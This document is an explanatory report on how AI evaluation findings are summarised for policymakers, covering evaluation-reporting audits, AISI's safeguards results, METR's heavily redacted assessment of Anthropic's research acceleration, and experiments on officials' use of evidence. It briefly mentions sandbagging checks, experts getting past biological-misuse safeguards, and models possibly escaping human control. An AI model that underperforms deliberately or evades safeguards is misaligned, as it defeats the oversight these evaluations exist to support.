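Reuel and colleagues chose not to assign letter grades, pass marks or rankings for completeness. They wanted to make reporting choices visible without enforcing a standard. They argue that whether a score is good enough depends on the use and the country. They also worried that developers would present a high completeness score as proof of a good test, when the score only shows that someone filled in the fields.

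Without a grade, an official who wants a conclusion gets only facts about the evidence. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* partly fills this gap by listing statements that officials can responsibly make. They can say what share of a model's results is fully documented, what share comes from independent evaluators, or that the database contains no safety results for the model. They should not say that a model "ranks #1". This advice is sensible, but it fits poorly with a default view that shows each model's rank.

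### What the audit counted

Reuel and colleagues used the site to audit public reporting on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Their four main figures are easy to misquote because each has a different denominator:

| Figure | What it counts | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| 96.5% | Combinations of model, benchmark and metric with at least one setting missing from the record (48,698 of 50,461) | That 96.5% of scores are wrong |
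| 10.7% | Median share of the 28 fields filled in, across 635 benchmarks | That benchmark creators documented only a tenth of their work |
| 98.2% | Pairs of model and benchmark with results from only one party (out of 49,865) | That the developer reported them all |
| 51.9% | Groups of results from several organisations with a gap above the 5% threshold (94 of 181) | That half of all AI scores are in dispute |

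A setting can be missing from the record because nobody published it or because the database didn't capture it. On 180 pairs that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the developers' records contained an average of 0% of the basic settings, and the outsiders' contained 16.6%. Developers may well disclose less, but an average of exactly zero could also mean the software missed details in their announcements.

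The 10.7% figure is 3 fields out of 28. Most of the missing fields come from "benchmark cards", which another project generates automatically, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a card were 93% complete and the rest were 11% complete. The median is therefore low mostly because two-thirds of the benchmarks had no card. Reuel and colleagues headed this finding "benchmark-level documentation is thin", which may be true, but the median reflects gaps in their database more than gaps in the benchmarks' documentation.

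Besides the 51.9% figure, Reuel and colleagues reported from the same data that scores diverged in 7.2% of the pairs with more than one reporting party, or roughly 65 of 900. The second figure is probably lower because it includes pairs where the parties had no metric in common. If so, 51.9% is the better measure of how often comparable results disagree, though it rests on only 181 groups. In a sample of 200 benchmark names, the site's software matched only 77.4% correctly, and a wrong match can create a false disagreement or hide a real one.

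By November 2026, the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, the site's homepage, reported that 78% of results had a missing item and put disagreement between parties at 21%. The fall from 96.5% to 78% is weak evidence that evaluators had become more open, because the database had grown to 134,652 combinations and the site's list of requested items had changed.

### A card that fits on a page

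*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), a simpler proposal with a similar name, uses a fixed table, or card, for each model. Its review of 68 papers found that evaluation reports were hard to reproduce, find, understand and challenge. Every reader sees the same card, which lists the languages tested, the capability and safety scores, how the evaluator prompted the model, and any outside risk assessment.

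They filled in cards for three models using public documents. An official can see at a glance that the card for Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 has 13 capability scores, no metric for any of them, and an empty safety section. The card for OLMo 2, an open model, gives a single safety score of 80.6. That score is an average over six datasets, so it doesn't show how the model did on any particular risk.

A fixed card is easy to attach to a briefing and doesn't change. The Evaluation Cards site rebuilds its data every day, so anyone who quotes it needs to give the date. But readers can't trace a score on a fixed card to the evidence behind it, and the card's layout can mislead them. When Dhar and colleagues couldn't establish how Google had prompted Gemini, they put the scores in the column for "alternative prompting". Someone who saw only the card would think the prompting method was known.

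Neither group has shown that policymakers understand its format better than an ordinary report. Dhar and colleagues recommend testing concise cards against detailed ones with real users. Reuel and colleagues' interviewees were encouraging, and one called the time the site saves "huge", but the group has not yet tested the site systematically.

### When the layers disagree

Even specialists in reporting let the layers of their reports become inconsistent. The abstract of the Evaluation Cards paper gives 10 interviews and 101,843 results, while the introduction gives 12 and 101,955. Those slips are harmless, but the two meanings of "completeness" could mislead readers. In the paper, it is the share of documentation fields filled in for a benchmark. The EvalEval Coalition's guide for policymakers presents it as whether anyone tested the relevant risk areas. An official who saw "11% complete"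 after reading the guide could conclude that almost nobody had checked for danger, when the benchmark might just lack a card.

The guide also describes an undisclosed detail as "a claim intentionally not made". Reuel and colleagues more carefully allow that perhaps nobody captured the information. A minister who relied on the guide could accuse a company of hiding something it had published elsewhere.

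The same thing happened with another part of AISI's report. AISI checked over 2,700 test transcripts for signs that models were deliberately underperforming without being told to. It found none, but noted that its methods might have missed some cases. The UK government told the press that "No models in AISI's tests showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour". The government was claiming that a broad range of behaviour was absent, when AISI had only reported that it didn't detect one kind.

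Such differences matter most in the top layer, because many readers will go no further. RAND's Wei expects ministers to spend about a minute on a summary, so the careful captions in AISI's full report can help them only if an adviser reads those captions. Layers can even make matters worse, because evaluators can answer any criticism of a misleading headline by saying that the details are in the report. A top layer should be judged by whether its claims would mislead someone who reads nothing else.

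Someone also has to choose which findings go at the top. The government led with the 40-fold improvement, though it could have led with a finding from the same chapter on safeguards that some recent systems were still open to basic attacks. Reuel and colleagues put 51.9% in their introduction and left 7.2% for later. Neither choice was necessarily dishonest, but each supported a claim its authors had reason to make, either that a government programme works or that a reporting problem needs a tool. Handing the choice to a press office doesn't remove the problem, since the office has its own interests and knows less about the tests.

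### Keeping the layers together

Every headline sentence should point to the particular section or table that supports it, not to the report as a whole. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* includes this among its principles, which say that each number cites its source and each overall figure can be traced to the individual results. Before publication, someone who didn't write the summary should follow every pointer and compare each sentence with its evidence. In AISI's case, this check would probably have caught the expert's "up to 10 years" in a few minutes.

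When a number moves to a higher layer of the report, the conditions that limit it should move too. The 40-fold figure, for example, applies only to the two models and to biological misuse. If there is no room for these conditions, the writer should pick a different finding, because a number that needs a paragraph of explanation is a poor choice for a headline. Technical terms should have the same definition in every layer.

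Evaluators should finish the full report before they write the short versions, put the same date on all of them, and correct any error in every version. The choice of headline findings is harder to check, but evaluators can make it less arbitrary by settling beforehand which decision the report should inform. They can also name whoever chose the findings and print the most important contrary finding beside them.

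Applied to AISI's safeguards finding, these rules might produce the following layers:

| Layer | Text |
|---|---|
| Press release | An expert needed over seven hours to get past one leading model's protections against biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for a model released six months earlier. AISI got past the safeguards of every system it tested. (Full report, section 4) |
| Executive summary | The same two sentences, followed by: "Protection varied widely between companies and was often weaker outside biology, so these two models do not show a general trend. The times are for experts, and we expect that a novice would need far longer." |
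| Technical record | The version and release date of each model, the number of experts and their experience, the time each expert spent, and the rule for counting an attempt as successful |

The press release entry, excluding its pointer, is one word shorter than the government's original. AISI's public report names neither model, so it lacks some of the information in the bottom row, and a specialist who followed the pointer still couldn't repeat the comparison.

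## What can a headline claim when the evidence is withheld?

AISI withheld only the names of two models, but METR had to withhold far more from its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

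Governments have good reason to want to know whether AI helps a company build its next model sooner. If it does, outsiders have less time to assess each model before the company is using a stronger one internally.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and staff use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

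Some of the scores belonged to models that Anthropic had never released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that these models are dated from the day they became available to most employees, so they can be placed on the same timeline as the released ones. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR still got more access than it had expected.

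The internal scores changed the result. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that, with public models alone, someone could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Adding the newest internal models makes that argument hard to sustain and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

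METR disclosed two problems with the process. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety midway through the process, before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of the METR team had also discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

### How METR arrived at "around twice the rate"

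METR's headline conclusion compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. It covers only "well-specified" tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR described its uncertainty as high and wrote that it would not be surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Most, but not all, of the team agreed with the conclusion.

The part that outsiders can examine rests on AECI, Anthropic's version of the multi-benchmark Epoch Capabilities Index. Several numbers from the assessment look alike but measure different things:

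| Figure | What it is |
|---|---|
| About 2 (1.3 to 3) | METR's judgment of the acceleration, based on everything it saw |
| 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Growth in index scores since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | The range of index results under other reasonable choices of analysis |
| 1.4 | The index result when METR included other companies' models |
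| About 80% | METR's subjective estimate of how much of the acceleration is due to AI |
| About 12 | How many times faster staff said the best internal model made them at their own work |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. Varying those assumptions gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the data give little reason to prefer 1.9. METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier scores, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Anthropic may also have had a period of slow progress before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger than it is.

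METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. The 80% is AI's share of the acceleration as of October 2026, but it is easy to misread as the share of all research that AI does. If the pace doubled, 80% of the increase would mean that AI alone had raised the pace to 1.8 times its old level. At the ends of METR's range, the same calculation gives 1.24 and 2.6 times.

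The 12 comes from informal polls on Slack, where staff voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how it could still be compatible with a mere doubling of progress. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Her argument has four steps:

1. Models improve through more training compute and through better algorithms. If compute is growing no faster than before and overall progress has doubled, algorithms must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. (Those figures follow if compute supplied between a third and a half of the earlier progress.)
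2. The true figure is uncertain, so she uses 2 to 3.
3. Better algorithms need experiments as well as researchers. If the two matter equally, a threefold gain with no extra computing power for experiments needs nine times the labour, so the labour speed-up is the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9.
4. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings her estimate to about 10.

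The squaring in step 3 magnifies any error in the argument's initial doubling. Starting from 1.3 instead of 2, with the same shares for compute, gives a labour speed-up of only 2.1 to 2.6 times before the last step. Starting from 3 gives 16 to 25 times.

Reporters and bloggers changed details of the main finding within days. The Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) opened by reporting that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as "a year ago". METR's baseline was an average over about 19 months, and the story mentioned only further down that the finding was limited to well-specified tasks. The story's full headline attributed the claim to an "outside research group". Scripps News' headline, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), used "reportedly"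 instead of naming a source.

The range of 1.3 to 3 was reported less accurately. Mowshowitz called it a confidence interval, although METR had estimated it by judgment, not calculation. Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, presented it as a warning that the pace could accelerate further by that factor.

### What METR disclosed about the redactions

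METR put a redaction summary above its findings. In it, METR explained that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and that METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also quoted Anthropic's reason for the redactions, which was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

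A table further down lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found it hard even to describe some of the redactions without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. In a passage quoted by Brinsa, METR admitted that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

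The redactions weaken some conclusions more than others, as the table shows. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, and Cotra notes that it also redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. A government planning for 2027 would care more about these two conclusions than about the index, but the public evidence for them is the thinnest.

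Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that it has a stronger case than it could publish. METR's summary gives that reading only limited support, because METR also says there that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's overall judgment is also close to the result of the published index analysis alone. The redacted evidence may have made METR more confident that the acceleration was real, but it doesn't seem to have changed the central estimate much.

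### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

On the same day, METR published a shorter document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), about how Anthropic had described the acceleration itself. The review compares the company's conclusions with a private version of its August report, which Anthropic had shared along with other internal data.

The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's rules include a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". As Cotra paraphrases the rules, Anthropic reaches that threshold when overall capabilities progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) list an update to this threshold among the changes since the previous report. METR measured something slightly different,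 because its baseline was a fixed period and its conclusion covered only well-specified tasks.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) told readers in August that the company was seeing signs of acceleration in automated research. The wording of the public report was more reassuring than that of the private one, according to Brinsa:

| | Wording or estimate |
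|---|---|
| Public version, August | AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Private version, August | A central estimate just below 2, more likely too high than too low, though "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
| METR's calculation from the private figures | One leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 |

Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". These details are second-hand, but METR's own summary of the review is consistent with them. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

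A rough calculation shows how little "not yet" conveys about an estimate of 1.97. Suppose the estimate had the same spread as METR's later judgment, 1.3 to 3, and treat that as a 95% range on a logarithmic scale:

- Standard deviation: (ln 3 − ln 1.3) / (2 × 1.96) = 0.213
- Distance from the estimate to the threshold: ln 2 − ln 1.97 = 0.015
- In standard deviations: 0.015 / 0.213 = 0.07

The chance that the true figure was above 2 would then be about 47%. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, which would lower that chance. Still, a reader of the public version would probably not have guessed that the question was so close.

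Anthropic could fairly reply that whether a threshold has been passed is a yes-or-no question, and that "not yet" answers it. As with a grade near a cut-off, the remedy is to print the estimate beside the threshold: "about 1.97, just under our threshold of 2, and we may already have passed it". This wording would have been as true as the published one, without revealing how any model was trained.

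By November Anthropic had changed its own wording. Cotra reports that the company stated in its filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling rules, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. Cotra went further than METR's review and inferred from the public assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

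### What other redaction statements leave out

METR has published redaction statements on several earlier assessments, with different terms each time. After its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, a commenter on the forum LessWrong asked about the redactions, and METR's Sato listed them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's review of another section of Anthropic's August report, had no redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents inside four companies.

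| Assessment | What the company could do | What METR disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 report, 2025 | Review the text before publication | Cuts to a checklist, to extracts from the model's reasoning and to background on an interim report, with no effect on the conclusions |
| Frontier Risk Report, covering February to March 2026 | Redact its own non-public information, or leave the project silently, but not block the final report | No further redactions important to the conclusions, except where noted |
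| Misalignment review, 20 October 2026 | Redact any part, or veto publication | No redactions, and no changed conclusions |
| Research acceleration, 5 November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Redaction of most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Readers can't reliably judge how much a company interfered with a review by how much it redacted. Anthropic had the most power over the October review and removed nothing from it. Jurkovic and colleagues describe that review as relatively lightweight and based only on the company's internal risk report. An evaluator who sees more confidential data will usually have more to leave out.

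A reassuring statement also depends on what the evaluator counts as important. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR noted a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Companies removed several details that supported its main claims, and METR did not mark those cuts. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR disclosed all of this and explained that its work depends on good relationships with the companies it assesses.

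Because companies could leave silently, readers can't tell whether any did. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI appear in the report, but it would look the same if a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn after an embarrassing result.

A report can also rely on withheld evidence even when nothing in it is redacted. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contained no specific redactions on which the company wanted METR's comments, yet METR found that it relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey that readers saw only in summary. In its review of the automated research section, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey was too small and its questions too coarse, flaws that METR could identify only because it knew how the survey had worked.

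The most useful statements include the evaluator's opinion of the redactions. METR (2026) had the unredacted original when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and its criteria included the scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them. According to Brinsa, METR reported Anthropic's reason in November without endorsing it. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access, so the lack of an objection may not mean approval.

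### Parliament asks for the rest

On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the complete report. According to Faisal's account of the letter, Byrne set a deadline of 4 December and wanted an explanation of each redaction if Anthropic refused.

On the day of the deadline, Anthropic refused to share the unredacted report or the omitted material with the committee. In a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, said all the redactions were made because the information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other AI developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

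White's summary of the finding is more careful than most of the press coverage. It keeps the word "likely", the reference to well-specified tasks and the exact baseline, and notes "substantial uncertainty" about the share due to AI. It omits the range of 1.3 to 3. White also wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but did not address the August wording.

Byrne (2026) replied by letter the same day, narrowing the request to a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that commercial sensitivity might justify keeping material out of a publication but "does not preclude" confidential disclosure to a committee with a duty of scrutiny. Byrne added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

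Byrne has the stronger argument, because White explains in the letter why rivals should not see the evidence, but not why a committee should not see it in private. Anthropic could still reasonably worry about leaks, or about how well MPs could interpret internal training data without help. It could address the second worry by showing the material to AISI's specialists and letting them advise the committee. White praises the company's work with AISI in the letter but does not offer to do this.

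Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report, as the journalist Kelsey Piper had suggested earlier. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if the alternative was no report at all. That is a real possibility when access is voluntary, and if a legislature forced disclosure from the one company that had granted access, other companies might be less willing to grant it.

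### Who should see what

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's guidance gives three reasons for an evaluator to withhold details. Each has a partial substitute that the evaluator can publish, although ISED is less specific about some than others:

| Reason to withhold | Example | What to publish instead |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Questions and answers about making weapons | How the evaluator built and checked the dataset, with invented examples |
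| Attack methods | Prompts that get past a model's safeguards | A general description that doesn't let readers work out the method |
| Contamination | Test questions that could end up in training data | Part of the test, with a large share held back |

Commercial secrecy isn't on the list. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds it and gives compute and training information as examples of what the company can't share publicly. The redactions in METR's assessment were of this kind.

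Anthropic's reason is partly about safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for companies to slow AI development, and anyone who shares his worry should be reluctant to publish methods that would help rivals go faster. But the secrecy also protects a company that, Chan and Huamani reported, was preparing for what could be the largest stock market listing ever. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed to a given redaction.

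They may not need to if someone they trust can see the evidence. The Canadian institute recommends different levels of detail for three audiences:

- The public gets enough to understand the result, without details that would make misuse easier.
- Trusted bodies, such as governments, networks of evaluators and independent oversight organisations, can get sensitive material under suitable controls.
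- The developer gets the full findings, including weaknesses it needs to fix.

Under this scheme, Byrne's second request belongs with the trusted bodies. In METR's case the developer already had everything, the public got the conclusions and the index analysis, and METR was the only outside body known to have seen the rest. METR has proposed similar arrangements, with disclosure to governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries, according to a summary by PulseAugur. METR acknowledges that companies might avoid looking for risks they would then have to disclose.

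Anthropic's approach is to give evaluators deep access and have them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with everyone else. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that this is enough while the science is so young. Companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could verify, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A financial auditor can vouch for confidential accounts because the profession agrees on what a profit is. Without such agreement about AI risk, two competent evaluators could draw different conclusions from the same redacted data, and the public would learn only the conclusion of whichever evaluator had access. METR's admission that its redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations supports this objection.

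### What a reader can infer

A conclusion without its evidence is still testimony from people who saw the evidence. Its value depends on their competence, their independence and what would have happened if they had concluded otherwise. METR does fairly well on the first two. It kept control of its methods and conclusions, relies on donations and disclosed its conflicts. It does less well on the third because it wants to be invited back.

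Anthropic's agreement adds less support than it might seem to, because a company's admission is most convincing when it hurts the company, and this one also helped Anthropic. Faster progress brings Anthropic closer to a threshold that triggers obligations, but it also supports Amodei's call for the whole industry to slow down, and investors may well see it as good news.

Readers should also treat each conclusion separately, because the redactions affect them unequally:

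| Claim | What the public can check | How to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models are improving faster on well-specified tasks | Every published version of the index estimate is above 1 | As a finding |
| The pace has about doubled | The main index estimate is 1.9, but others run from 1.1 to 2.9 | As METR's judgment, with its range |
| AI is the main cause | Staff accounts and informal polls | As METR's tentative estimate |
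| Nothing obvious will stop further acceleration within a year | Very little | Only in a briefing that mentions the redaction |

If Anthropic had agreed, METR could have said more about the hidden evidence without revealing it. For example, it might have written that "of eight redacted measures, six pointed to an acceleration above 1.5 and none to a slowdown" (these numbers are invented). Readers could then have distinguished consistent evidence from a single striking chart, which they can't do from the phrase "a majority of the evidence".

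A headline conclusion for a minister might read:

> METR, a non-profit that spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, judges that the company is improving its AI models about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as in 2024–25 on tasks with clear answers. METR thinks AI is the main reason for the speedup, but is unsure. Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions.

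If there is room for only one sentence, "METR judges that Anthropic's AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, but Anthropic withheld key evidence" includes both the source and the redaction in 16 words. It omits the range and the kind of task, which the adviser should have ready. An editor may well cut everything after the comma. The verb would then matter most, because "judges" signals an opinion from someone who saw the data, while "finds" or "shows" would suggest that readers could look at the data themselves.

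## Do policymakers understand and use what they are given?

The difference between "METR judges" and "METR finds" matters only if officials notice it. Several experiments on officials show which parts of a finding they notice and act on, though nearly all used findings about public programmes such as tax letters and school meals.

### Does hearing a finding change policy?

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) tested whether telling political leaders about research changes what their governments do. At a training convention for newly elected Brazilian mayors in Brasília in late 2016, the researchers invited a random 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue. The presenter explained that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes, reported the size of the effect in several studies, and handed out a short policy brief.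 Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which group each mayor belonged to phoned the municipalities and asked whether they sent such letters.

Hjort and colleagues invited some Brazilian mayors to a session about research showing that reminder letters increase tax compliance. About 32% of municipalities in the uninvited group used such letters, and attending the session raised that by 10.3 percentage points. Only 38% of the invited mayors came, and they tended to be younger and better educated, so comparing attendees with everyone else would have been misleading. The study instead compared all the invited mayors with all the others, found a gap of about 4 points (0.38 × 10.3), and divided it by the attendance rate to estimate the effect of attending.

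The estimated effect was 10.3 points with a standard error of 5.3, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.1 to 20.7 points. The session probably worked, but the data are compatible with no effect. The paper's abstract reports the 10 points without an interval.

The information also spread within town halls. Interviewers asked mayors and tax officials how much the letters raise tax payments. In municipalities whose mayor had attended the session, both groups' answers were about 20% closer to the figure given there. The printed brief may have helped, since a mayor could pass it on.

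Hjort and colleagues could not rule out that a recommendation with no research behind it would have worked just as well. The letters were also cheap, simple and uncontroversial, so recommending them is similar to asking companies to install security updates but unlike asking a government to delay the release of an AI model.

### Do officials notice how strong the evidence is?

In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 Brazilian officials, mostly mayors, to guess how much an early-childhood programme would raise test scores in their own municipality. The officials then saw the result of a real study and guessed again. The weight they gave the study is:

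weight = (new guess − old guess) / (study result − old guess)

An official who first guesses 0.2, sees a study result of 0.5 and changes the guess to 0.3 has given the study a weight of one-third. The average weight in the first round was 0.37. About 28% of officials didn't change their guess at all, although the survey hid small changes because it accepted guesses only in steps of 0.1.

Officials gave larger studies more weight, but much less than statistical theory would justify. A study from Colombia was 10.9 times as large as one from Jamaica. If the smaller study should get a weight of one-third (odds of 0.5), the larger one should get about 84% (odds of about 5.4). The officials' answers imply a weight of only about 47%. This calculation assumes that the studies differ only in size, and it can't show whether officials trusted the large study too little or the small one too much.

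American local officials seem to pay even less attention to the quality of evidence. For *What policymakers want* (2026), Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos emailed 227,721 city and county employees in November 2025, and 1,713 took part. Each saw four tables comparing two invented programmes on 15 randomly varied features, and chose which programme, if any, to recommend.

| Change to the programme's description | Change in the chance of a recommendation |
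|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | +28 points |
| Favourable politics instead of unfavourable | +8.9 points |
| Lower cost instead of higher | +5.7 points |
| Statistically significant result instead of insignificant | +4.2 points |
| 5,000 participants instead of 20 | +3.2 points |
| Randomised experiment instead of a focus group | +2.2 points (could be chance) |

Officials rated programmes with large effects as more rigorously tested, although the researchers had assigned the test method at random. Policymakers may likewise overestimate the rigour of an AI evaluation with a dramatic result.

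Officials were also over 10 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when the table gave the effect as a percentage change rather than in percentage points or standard deviations. In the version about evictions, the starting rate was 6% and a large effect was half a standard deviation, or 1.5 percentage points, so "25% lower" and "1.5 points lower" described the same result. An evaluator who writes "51% better at hacking" instead of "21 percentage points more" probably gains attention in the same way.

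Fewer than 1% of the people Spohn and colleagues emailed took part, only 2.5% of those were elected, and their answers had no practical consequences. Their results differ somewhat from the Brazilian ones, where sample size had a clear effect. One possible reason is that the Brazilian officials learned only two facts about each study, its location and its size, while the Americans had 15 rows to read. If so, a headline with one or two limits would work better than a long list. But in pilots, Spohn and colleagues found no systematic difference between tables with fewer than 10 rows and tables with more than 20, so any advantage may exist only for very short texts.

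### Do they neglect uncertainty?

Vivalt and Coville (2023) studied 400 people for *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, meeting most of them at workshops or headquarters of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About 85 were government officials, and the rest were aid-agency staff and researchers. The officials knew less about the programmes than the researchers did, but expected larger effects and were more certain about them.

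Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme on school enrolment. They then saw two invented results with a narrow confidence interval, a wide one or none, and assigned the probabilities again. In most versions of the analysis, they gave good news more weight than bad. The evidence that they neglected the width of the interval is more mixed. The effect was statistically significant in only one of three regressions, though a separate estimate of the size of the bias also suggested neglect among officials, aid staff and researchers. The abstract states more definitely that participants "are relatively insensitive to confidence intervals".

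Vivalt and Coville simulated what these biases would do to someone who read six studies. The person would expect an effect of 4.5 points instead of 4.1, which is a small error, but their 95% range would be 2.2 points wide when it should be 3.2.

In a more encouraging part of the experiment, Vivalt and Coville asked 308 participants to divide a small fund between cash transfers, school meals and further research, and promised to carry out one person's choice. People who saw wide intervals for cash transfers (5 points either side instead of 2) gave that programme 8.4 percentage points less of the money and research 5.7 points more, which is a sensible response to uncertainty. An AI evaluator who reports a wide range may likewise persuade a government to pay for more testing.

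Sample sizes may be easier to understand than intervals. In a follow-up with online workers instead of officials, Vivalt and Coville asked how many tokens people would pay to see results of different precision, and compared the answers with what an ideal statistician would pay:

| How the offer described precision | Most precise result | Least precise result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal statistician | 39.8 tokens | 4.9 tokens | 34.9 |
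| As a 95% confidence interval | 22.4 | 17.4 | 5.0 |
| As a sample size | 25.9 | 14.6 | 11.3 |

Showing people sample sizes more than doubled their sensitivity to precision but left it at a third of the ideal. The workers would also pay more for a 99% interval than for a 95% interval that contained the same information, so people can prefer a format that adds no information.

An AI evaluator can apply this by printing the count beside the range, as in "3 of 10 attempts (11% to 60%)". If the claim is about tasks in general, the evaluator should count separate tasks, not repeated runs.

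### Two formats that helped

Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked senior US federal employees what stops them from using evidence. The most common answers were that they were unsure how to act on it and found it hard to interpret what it implied. Toma and Bell then tested two ways of making evidence easier to interpret. *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*, a US government summary of the work by the Office of Evaluation Sciences, reports that 192 employees from 22 agencies took part in 2021.

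The employees read descriptions of six invented programmes, which stated how many people each one reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether it changed the final outcome or only a step towards it. They then gave the highest cost at which they would fund each one. Toma and Bell calculated the elasticity of these valuations, which is the percentage by which the valuation rises when the programme's impact rises by 1%. An elasticity of 1 means a programme with twice the impact is valued twice as highly.

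On its own, a programme description produced an elasticity of 0.33. One of the two aids put a pair of similar programmes side by side. The other, an "impact calculator", converted the total cost into a yearly cost per person affected, which employees could have worked out from the figures they already had. If the elasticity stays constant, its effects are:

| Presentation | Elasticity | Value if impact doubles | Value if impact is ten times larger |
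|---|---|---|---|
| One programme alone | 0.33 | 26% more | 2.1 times |
| With the impact calculator | 0.53 | 44% more | 3.4 times |
| Two programmes side by side | 0.59 | 51% more | 3.9 times |

The Office of Evaluation Sciences reports in its summary that a 100% increase in impact raised valuations by 33%. This applies the elasticity of 0.33 directly to a doubling, but under constant elasticity a doubling raises valuations by 26% (2^0.33 = 1.26). Even specialists in presenting evidence can introduce a small error when they put a statistic into plain English.

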